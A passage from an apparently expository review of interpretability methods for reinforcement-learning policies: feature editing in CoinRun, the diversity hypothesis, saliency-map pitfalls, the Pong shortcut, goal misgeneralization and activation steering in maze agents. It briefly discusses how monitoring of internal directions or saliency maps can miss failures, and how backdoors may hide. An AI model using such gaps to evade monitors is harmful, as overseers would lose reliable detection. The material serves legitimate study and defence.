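and multiplied it into the weights of the next layer. The next layer then receives P**a** instead of the activations **a**, which is the same except that the part along **v** is missing. Besides the buzzsaw direction, whose removal raised losses to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, the researchers removed the direction for left-moving enemies, which raised losses to those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

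To measure how completely the edit had blinded the policy to buzzsaws, the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible and let the original policy play. It lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so the edit had achieved only about 39 per cent of the effect of full blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 per cent, but going further harmed the agent's other abilities. The policy must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. An adversary who suppressed only this direction would often fail, and a defender who monitored only this direction would miss attacks on the other detection mechanisms.

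### The diversity hypothesis

All of these results come from the third of the five convolutional layers. The researchers found it much harder to identify interpretable features in the other four. The earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour patterns, and the later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

They noticed that this matched how the game varies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, explains that the game generates each level from a number called a seed, so it can produce an almost unlimited number of levels with different arrangements of obstacles. But every level uses the same small set of pictures and the same few rules. The third layer finds objects, whose positions vary from level to level.

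This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, according to which a network usually learns features that people can interpret at a particular level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. Colours and edges are at a low level of abstraction, objects are at a higher one, and the rules of the game are at a higher level still.

The reasoning behind "only if" is that a feature has to be fairly general for people to make sense of it, and a network trained on a few situations can memorize them instead of learning anything general. The authors do not mean "if" strictly, since no amount of variety in the clouds will produce a cloud detector if clouds do not matter for the task. They still expect "if" to hold very often, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what prevents networks from generalizing.

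The pattern across layers is only weak evidence, because some of the contrast between layers may come from the architecture. The researchers chose the architecture partly for interpretability, and they say that using five convolutional layers instead of 12 mattered most. This concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several and mixing them with less interpretable ones.

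A better test is to vary the training diversity. The researchers trained two policies for each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They tested each policy on unseen levels, and two of the researchers independently judged the features from the factorization. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two policies at each size and, for the features, over both judges.

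| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every policy completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on, so poor training does not explain the differences between them. For the policy trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent progressed, which suggests that the policy had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind this estimate corresponded to irrelevant background objects.

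The two columns of averages rise together overall, but not at every step. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the share of interpretable features did not increase. Between 3,000 and 10,000 training levels, that share nearly doubled, although policies trained with 3,000 already completed 90 per cent of unseen levels. A policy can apparently generalize fairly well before most of its features are interpretable.

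The authors describe several flaws in their method. The judges did not know how many levels each policy had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate a trend. The judgements were also subjective. For one of the 100-level policies, one judge found 53 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 9 per cent. The authors call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

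Another problem is that the scoring rule partly measured whether features were sensible ones for playing CoinRun, not only whether judges could understand them. A feature that tracks a background cactus, which the policy could use to locate itself in a memorised level, would fail because backgrounds should not matter, even though "this responds to the cactus in level 12" is easy to understand. Measuring whether features are sensible is close to measuring generalization, so we should expect the scores to be somewhat related to generalization even if diversity does not make features easier to understand.

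### A narrow game with some interpretable features

If "only if" is right, a policy trained on one fixed game should have few interpretable features. DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of small DQNs that play the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some features were interpretable. One activated on a recognisable kind of situation and pushed the agent towards some directions and away from others. However, there were fewer interpretable features than in similar work on language models, and many features were dead, meaning they never activated. The published version, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (2026), also reports interpretable features.

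This is not a clear counterexample. The mazes are fixed, but the positions of the ghosts and remaining pellets change constantly, so the game may be diverse in where its objects are. Norton's Pong policies are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because some of their neurons had identifiable roles even though the game had no randomness. Whether these neurons count against the hypothesis depends on whether knowing only a neuron's effect on the output is enough to call it interpretable.

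A feature can also look general on ordinary frames when it isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on more than 200 variations of Atari games, such as new colours or simpler rules. People adapt to these easily, but the agents often fail. A feature that seems to detect a nearby ghost might instead detect certain colours nearby, and only frames outside the training distribution would reveal the difference.

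### Diverse training without the expected features

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects keys to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a Heist policy with five convolutional layers, modelled on Hilton and colleagues' network. The policy trained on an unlimited supply of levels. If training diversity leads to interpretable features, we might expect channels in the middle layers to respond to blue keys, red keys or gems, as the CoinRun policy's channels did to coins and buzzsaws.

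The study found channels like this in the first layer, but not in later ones. To test the later layers, the researcher replayed the same route through a maze and changed only the object at the end. The same channels were active for every object, but at different strengths. As the agent moved, the channels' average activations for different objects rose and fell almost together, with correlations of about 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either.

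However, a linear probe on one of the later convolutional layers identified the agent's current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy. The researcher noticed that strongly negative activations marked the regions that the agent still had to visit. When he set the activations in three arms of a four-armed maze to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. The policy therefore had an interpretable mechanism, but it did not consist of one channel per object, so whether the hypothesis failed here depends on what counts as a feature.

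A defender of the hypothesis could also point out that Heist always requires the keys in the same order, so training varied the mazes but not which key comes next. The policy had learned this order so thoroughly that it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time even when nothing was locked. The results also come mostly from one stage of one training run, so another policy might be different.

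Filan's tests are harder to reconcile with the "if" part of the hypothesis, because one of them controlled the diversity almost completely. He generated images with two red, two blue and two green dots at random positions, and trained networks to predict the average distance between dots of the same colour. One network trained on nine million of these images. The obvious features to learn are the three distances, one for each colour. Linear probes could recover them only roughly from the last hidden layer, with about half the squared error of always guessing the mean. But the networks did not learn the task perfectly, so the poor probe results may reflect incomplete training, or a representation of distance that a linear probe cannot read.

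Missing features caused Filan's CoinRun networks to mispredict rewards. He edited real frames so that the character jumped up to a coin above it. The networks had predicted rewards close to 10 for the original frames, but less than 0.5 on average for the edited ones. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the end and never overhead, so the networks could predict rewards without learning what reaching a coin means in general.

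These cases show that the hypothesis is easy to protect, because whenever features are missing, someone can say that the training was not diverse in the right way. "Understanding RL Vision" suggests that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires, because randomly generated sprites did not help with feature visualization. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test unless somebody measures diversity before looking for features.

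### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of levels on another game. The closest work on Procgen is *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024), which added a module to PPO agents that sorts the network's activations into eight clusters during training. In Ninja, a platform game, one cluster contained moments when the character walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one. Fifteen people watched clips from three of the games, grouped by cluster, and rated statements about them, for example that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

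This suggests that people can interpret both skills and objects, although Hilton and colleagues found CoinRun's higher-level features hard to interpret. But the agents all trained on the full range of levels, so there were no narrowly trained agents to compare them with. The module also influences training, and activations from ordinary PPO did not form clear clusters, so some of the clustering may come from the module.

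The clusters did reveal a shortcut in Jumper, where the agent looks for a carrot with the help of an on-screen radar. Zhang and colleagues suspected that clusters that seemed to be about touching the carrot actually depended on the radar. When they erased the carrot from a frame, the frame stayed in the same cluster.

Adding training levels increases both the amount of data and its variety. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied the two separately, outside reinforcement learning, using synthetic data. The task was to select the relevant features and ignore misleading correlations. Increasing a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 raised selection accuracy from 20 to 100 per cent, while using ten times as many samples raised it from 70 to 100 per cent. These results support the idea that diversity favours general features, but they do not show that people will find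 those features easier to interpret.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained very small networks on limited datasets. The networks stored individual training examples when data was scarce and general features when there was more of it. According to a later note from the AI company Anthropic, the first happens with up to about 1,000 examples and the second with more than 10,000. The CoinRun features became interpretable over a similar range of training levels, but this is probably a coincidence, given how different the networks are. The shift from storing examples to storing features is more informative, because a direction that stores one memorised example is unlikely to be meaningful for a new one.

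Diversity may also reduce the number of rival explanations for the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) varied the training distribution of small networks 100 times and counted the circuits that could explain each network's behaviour. More evenly balanced distributions led to fewer circuits and fewer interpretations in total, but more possible interpretations per circuit. A second counting method, which starts from candidate algorithms and looks for them in the network, showed no significant effect.

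For language models, the evidence is less direct. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models that researchers train to have a particular quirk, to test whether interpretability methods find it. Two models with the same quirk at the same strength, trained by the same method, could still differ substantially in interpretability if their training data came from different sources. Models trained on synthetic data were consistently less interpretable. Synthetic text may be less varied, but the study did not test whether that was the reason.

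The same study mentions an opposing hypothesis that mixing in unrelated data may make a quirk harder to find. Both could be true, because varied training might make a network's common features clearer while making a rare one harder to spot among them, which matters if the rare feature is a backdoor.

### Non-robust features

Hilton and colleagues also ask whether the features that arise without diversity are related to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the image can disrupt. Some researchers think networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they rely on such patterns. A policy that recognises buzzsaws from a few pixels seems to rely on one. If the two kinds of feature are the same, a policy with many unreadable features should also be easy to fool with small perturbations, and adversarial training should make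 its features more readable.

Filan's work partly tests the second prediction. He repeatedly optimized frames to get a high predicted reward from a CoinRun network, then added them to its training data with a reward of 0. Only one training scheme worked. The resulting network predicted almost no reward for random noise, while earlier networks had often predicted at least as much for noise as for reaching a coin. New optimized frames still fooled it, but it predicted rewards of around 21 for them instead of around 100. A few of these frames contained something like a smeared character landing on a coin.

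The adversarially trained network's representations were no better in other respects. When the coin was visible, a linear probe on the network's most informative layer estimated the distance to it with a squared error of 1.22, compared with 0.86 for the original network and 1.83 for always guessing the average. The network still predicted almost no reward when the coin was above the character. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unreadable and non-robust features are the same, because the network was worse at predicting reward in general, which Filan notes could explain its poor representations.

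## Saliency maps: what they show about a policy and what they miss

The CoinRun analysis depended on finding a hidden layer whose features people could name, and many policies may not have one. A saliency map relates the output directly to the pixels, so researchers can make one for almost any policy that takes images as input. It is harder to work out what the bright patches in the map mean.

### Computing a map

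Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that blurs one small region of the frame at a time and measures how much the outputs change. For a frame I and a position (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a blurred copy of the frame, and M is a mask that equals 1 at (i, j) and fades towards 0 within a few pixels. The altered frame is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. If the ball in Pong is at that position, it becomes a smudge, and the network has less information about where the ball is. Covering the region with a grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges that the network might treat as something else.

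The network then processes both frames. If z(a) is the score for action a before softmax, and z′(a) is the score on the altered frame, the saliency of the position is

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))², with the sum over all actions a

For example, if three actions have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the blur changes them to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5, the saliency is ½ (0.64 + 0.36 + 0) = 0.5. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered frames for an 80 by 80 image, and stretched the resulting grid to cover the frame.

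The formula squares each change in score, which removes its sign, so the map does not show which action a region favoured. A region can also be salient without affecting behaviour. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but softmax gives the same probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues still used the scores rather than the probabilities because the maps came out sharper.

Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. One is integrated gradients, which the CoinRun researchers applied to a hidden layer.

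### How a policy's map differs from a classifier's

A classifier's map usually explains the score for one label, so researchers can check it against the position of the labelled object. If the label is "robin" and the map highlights the branch, something is wrong. A policy's map can't be checked this way because no label settles which part of the frame should matter. A good Pong player might reasonably watch the ball, either paddle, or all three.

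The critic also has a saliency map, computed as half the squared change in its value estimate. This map can differ a lot from the actor's. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim at it, and the critic's map highlighted the alien later, when the reward for hitting it was close.

Finally, a saliency map covers one frame, but the behaviour people want to explain takes many. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce around above the bricks. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's maps highlighted the far left of the wall for 70 frames while the agent dug there. This shows that the value estimate was sensitive to that area, but not that the agent had decided to dig a tunnel.

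Memory makes saliency maps harder to interpret. The researchers' agents were recurrent, and the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that remembers the ball from earlier frames may seem not to need it. As the ball approached in Pong, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle. The researchers attributed this to the predictable movement of the ball and the opponent. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent, but did not test this by changing the opponent.

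They tested whether maps can expose a shortcut they had planted. They trained networks to copy an expert's actions and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's choice. Control networks got random pixels in the same place. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. Among 31 students who watched videos of a Breakout agent of each kind, 35.5 per cent thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and this rose to 58.1 per cent when maps were added to the videos.

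### Testing claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses about a policy but cannot confirm them. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used a map as evidence about an agent. Forty of these claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Some were barely testable, such as the claim that an agent in a submarine game had misunderstood a diver as an enemy.

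A game draws each frame from an underlying state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks. Part of their argument is that blurring alters the frame but not the state, so it produces pictures the game would never draw, and the network's response to them may be meaningless. The claims are about parts of the state, such as tunnels. To test a claim about a tunnel, a researcher should move the tunnel and let the game draw the new frame.

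Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with an editable state. They first put each claim in the form "objects X are salient, so the agent has learned representation Y, which results in behaviour Z". They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm.

The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

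The second concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have been using the score to track its place on a memorised route. The researchers changed the display in four ways, for example by fixing the score at one number or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed.

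The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they get closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Maps made by blurring showed a weak correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency during ordinary play, from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. This relationship largely disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

The tests supported none of the three claims. The researchers chose these claims, which cover only two games, because they were popular or interesting, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the 46 published claims are false. The tests of the first and third claims also measured whether the map followed the object, not whether the agent did. An agent could aim at every tunnel even if its map varied with the tunnel's position. These two results are therefore stronger evidence against inferring the behaviour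 from the map than against the behaviour itself. In Amidar, where the researchers measured reward, the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but not how.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a seriously flawed policy whose saliency map looked sensible. Their maps for PPO and DQN agents that play Pong well highlighted the ball and both paddles.

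They discovered the flaw through a different kind of agent, which lists the objects in the frame, calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In the frame they examined, the tree's choice depended on the distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. Tracking the opponent's paddle works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

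To test whether the ordinary agents used the same shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The PPO agents had averaged 16.4 on the original game, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and the maximum is 21. With the opponent hidden, they scored about as low as an agent that moves at random.

A missing paddle might confuse a network simply because the image looks strange. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem. It modifies Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. Every object looks the same as before, and the ball is still visible.

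| Player | Original Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agents trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agents trained on the new version | not reported | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not reported | −20.1 |

The agents lost 28.6 points, while people, who were much worse at the original game, did about as well as before. This is a vulnerability in the sense that an opponent can cause large regret just by standing still. Agents with the same observations and actions can score 30.7 points more.

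The shortcut was also unnecessary. When the researchers removed the opponent from the decision-tree agents' list of objects, the agents scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

The maps revealed the planted hints in the earlier experiment because a good player has no reason to look at the top of the frame. But a good Pong player might well watch the opponent, so a bright patch on the opponent's paddle does not look suspicious.

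### Attention profiles over training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure maps instead of judging them by eye. They add up the saliency on each object and track the totals during training. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons in the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. The attention to an object o is

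h(o) = (1/N) Σ R(k) × R(o, k), with the sum over N frames and over neurons k

R(k) is the relevance of neuron k in the last hidden layer to the output, and R(o, k) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that neuron. Suppose one neuron accounts for 70 per cent of the output and gets half its relevance from the ball, and another accounts for 30 per cent and gets a tenth from the ball. The attention to the ball is then 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. The researchers used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any changes in the profile had to come from changes in the network.

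They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. In all four groups, attention moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle before performance noticeably improved. Later, attention to the bricks rose to about 60 per cent in DQN and in QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns, but stayed around 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost nothing. Changing the score display and the wall, which got little attention, made no measurable difference to any of them. QR-DQN had reached about the same score as A2C and PPO on the normal game, so its vulnerability could not have been predicted from performance alone.

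One possible cause is the replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse. With small buffers, attention to the bricks was only about 25 per cent, and the DQN agents coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents for each buffer size. Comparing buffer sizes still gives better evidence than comparing algorithms, which differ in many other ways.

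Beylier and colleagues also built their own versions of Pong. In one, a second ball had no effect on the reward, but the agents kept attending to it and sometimes went for it when they could reach only one ball. An adversary might be able to exploit this with a decoy.

These experiments show that a profile can point to a weakness that is not apparent from the score. But researchers have to choose the objects in advance, and a total for each object cannot represent a relation between two of them. In these versions of Pong too, the opponent always stays level with the main ball. The agents began to attend to the opponent's paddle before their own. We would expect this if they had learned the shortcut, but also if they were only monitoring the opponent. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by changing the opponent's behaviour.

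The saliency percentages also depend on the method used to compute them. The main differences between algorithms still appeared in three other kinds of saliency map, but in the custom Pong games those methods put more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background.

### Keeping attention in the right place

A profile is only useful if the saliency falls on the right object. Pham and Cangelosi point out in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that attention masks, maps that a network computes in a hidden layer as part of its normal operation, often miss that object. Convolutional filters usually overlap, so one object contributes to several positions in the hidden layer, and the mask can shift when it is stretched back over the frame.

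For example, if a filter eight pixels wide moves four pixels at a time across an 84-pixel frame, it has 20 positions. Stretching the mask to fit the frame gives each position 4.2 pixels. The first position covers the first eight pixels and is centred on 4, but its part of the stretched mask is centred on 2.1. Further layers can add to the error.

Pham and Cangelosi's network starts with filters that do not overlap, so each position in the mask corresponds to its own block of pixels. It gives each position a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and multiplies the features at each position by that position's weight.

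Ordinary overlapping layers follow, and they improve performance. On 57 Atari games, a version without them scored 6 to 9 per cent lower than a conventional network with attention, depending on whether we compare means or medians. The full design scored about 1 per cent lower than the conventional network on one measure and 8 per cent higher on the other.

Because the weights multiply the features, a position with a weight near zero can contribute very little to the action. A map made afterwards can't guarantee this as strongly. However, the researchers judged the masks only by eye and did not test whether they predict how the agent responds to changes in the game. Placing the highlights more accurately would not have exposed the Pong shortcut either, since the earlier maps had already highlighted the correct object.

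### Using a map for defence

A defender can use a saliency map to decide what to test first. The maps correctly highlighted the hint pixels, the Amidar score and the Breakout bricks, and in each case the obvious next step is to change that part of the frame and see whether the agent still plays well.

Saliency maps are less suitable for detecting failures while an agent is running. In Amidar, changing the score display ruined the agent's performance, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same, so someone monitoring the map would have noticed nothing.

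A policy can be vulnerable to changes in objects that have low saliency. If it can get the same information from two objects, blurring only one may have little effect on its output, so both will look unimportant even though the policy fails when both are missing. A map made from ordinary frames also cannot show how the policy will respond to something an adversary adds.

The Pong result suggests that defenders should also test the objects that a policy is supposed to watch. If a driving policy's saliency map highlights the car in front, the defender should run simulations with that car removed, and also with the car braking on an empty road or drifting out of its lane, to check whether the policy follows it.

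## Goals and plans inside policy networks

In Pong, the saliency maps highlighted the right objects but did not show how the agents would play once the opponent stood still. Knowing a policy's goal and, if it plans ahead, its next moves would help predict that. A single frame shows neither, so researchers look for them in the hidden layers. Much of this work uses mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

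### Linear probes and interventions

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough to predict a concept. If the concept is the direction in which an agent will leave a square, the classes are up, down, left, right and never. The probe has a list of weights **w**(k) for each class k and computes the score

ℓ(k) = **w**(k) · **g**

from the activations **g**. Researchers record activations while the policy plays, label them with the correct classes, and train the probe on them like any other classifier. The policy's own weights do not change.

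A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about the concept, but not that the policy uses it. The concept may be so obvious from the observation that a probe would succeed on almost any layer. Later layers may also ignore the information. The probe may even be detecting something else that always accompanies the concept. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so a probe trained to detect a nearby coin may instead be detecting the end of the level.

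Researchers can train a second probe on the observation alone to measure how much of the information is already available there. To find out whether the policy uses the information, they need to intervene on the activations by silencing them, replacing them with activations from a different input, or adding a direction to them. The first probe's weights for a class can serve as that direction. For example, if the weights are (1, −0.5) and the activations are (2, 1), the score is 1.5. Adding the weights to the activations gives (3, 0.5) and a score of 2.75. This addition always raises the probe's score for that class, so researchers need to check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

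Interventions can also give misleading results. A large change may push activations to values that never occur in play, and the policy may then fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. The evidence is much more convincing if the agent still plays competently but goes somewhere else, and if random changes of the same size rarely have this effect.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In unfamiliar conditions, a policy can keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than its training reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition requires that the policy earns little reward in the new environment and that, on average over its trajectories τ,

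Σ p(τ | R) η(R) > Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions. The left side of the inequality is the probability of τ for an agent that pursues some reward function R, averaged over many possible reward functions with weights η(R). The right side is the probability of τ for an unoptimised policy d, averaged over many such policies. An agent that walks straight to an empty corner should satisfy the inequality, and one that keeps bumping into walls should not. The researchers calculated both sides for a small grid world, but in their video games they inferred the goal from the agents' behaviour.

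Agents were trained in CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, at the right-hand end of the level, and then tested with it in a random reachable place. They still avoided obstacles and got to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. They often collected it only because it was in their way. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same failure, a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done better only because it is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

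The same team moved the coin for the policy that Hilton and colleagues had analysed, and this policy also ran past it. This is awkward for interpretability, because the policy has a direction that responds to coins and raises the value estimate. Once the coin was moved, it generally no longer raised that estimate. The direction did detect coins on ordinary frames, but this did not mean that the policy would pursue them.

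The value estimate can also give the wrong idea of the policy's goal. Langosco and colleagues' tests suggest that the CoinRun actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. In most levels, moving right leads to that wall.

Developers who know about the failure can easily prevent it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere.

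Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. The training data fit both goals equally well, so we can't call that choice wrong from the data alone.

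### The cheese channels

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the cheese goal inside one of these maze policies. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The mazes varied during training, but the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region.

When the researchers moved the cheese away from the corner, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A logistic regression predicted which it would reach with 82.4 per cent accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those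 same two points. The straight-line distance still helped predict the outcome after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. It should not affect an agent that only weighs path lengths, so Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Those activations changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly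 carry the cheese's position, but also something else.

The researchers then tried to redirect the policy. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position that corresponds to a chosen square, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they computed the probability of following the direct path to the chosen square, adjusted for its length:

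( π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ) )^(1/n)

For example, if a path has four steps and the policy takes the correct action with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the path's score is their geometric mean, about 0.73. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when only channel 55 was edited and 0.695 when all 11 channels were. These averages slightly overstate how well the method works, because the policy tends to head for the top right anyway, and squares far from that route were harder to target.

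Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, just as the CoinRun policy had more than one way of detecting buzzsaws. The retargeted policy also sometimes didn't go to the edited location, as the original sometimes doesn't go to the cheese. When the edit imitated cheese far from the top right corner, the policy tended to go to the corner instead. So the channels seem to pass the cheese's location to later layers, and the decision to pursue it depends on other things.

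A second method changes the whole layer. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner worked only when added. Neither vector seems to simply control how strongly the agent pursues a goal, because such a vector should work in both directions. The cheese vector seems to carry information about whether there is cheese in a particular place, and subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

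An attacker can exploit this policy without knowing about its internal representations, by placing the cheese far from the corner. Langosco and colleagues had already discovered this weakness from the policy's behaviour. The regression that predicts when the policy will fail also uses only the maze and the outcome. The internal work adds evidence that the policy still represents the cheese in mazes where the agent walks past it, so the policy doesn't fail simply because it can't detect the cheese.

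### Differences that behaviour does not reveal

Two policies can behave in the same way and still differ inside. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, study this in a simpler version of the cheese problem, an open 11 by 11 grid. In 40 per cent of training episodes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training typically goes through three phases:

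1. The agent moves up or left at random, whatever it observes.
2. It heads for the top left corner and picks up the cheese if it can do so on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

Their method, which *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) had proposed for policies, measures how strongly each part of the network depends on each starting position. It considers many slightly altered versions of the trained weights w, with probabilities

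p(w) ∝ exp(−nβG(w)) φ(w)

G(w) is the regret, nβ sets how strongly regret counts against a set of weights, and φ(w) is a prior that keeps them near the trained ones. The researchers then ask what would happen if a fraction h of episodes switched to the starting position s. The susceptibility of a component C, such as one convolutional block, is

χ(C, s) = (1/nβ) × ∂E[O(C)]/∂h, at h = 0

where O(C) measures how much regret increases when only the weights in C vary. A positive value means that more practice from s would make the component more complex, in the sense that the policy would tolerate fewer changes to its weights. A negative value means it would become simpler.

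In phase 1 the cheese did not affect the policy's actions, but the susceptibilities already separated the positions where moving up and left can reach the cheese from those where it cannot. A few other positions where the mouse was against one wall and the cheese was next to the top left corner also stood out. Elliott and colleagues guessed that these positions help the agent to reach phase 3, and tested this by removing them from training. The share of runs that reached phase 3 fell from 91.4 to 67.0 per cent. When they instead removed the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner, it fell only to 89.0 per cent.

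When phase 3 begins, the agent can reach the cheese from any side, but the susceptibilities form two clusters. One contains mouse positions below or to the right of the cheese, which the phase 2 policy already handled well. The researchers suggest that the network keeps a simple routine for these positions and has a more complex one for the others.

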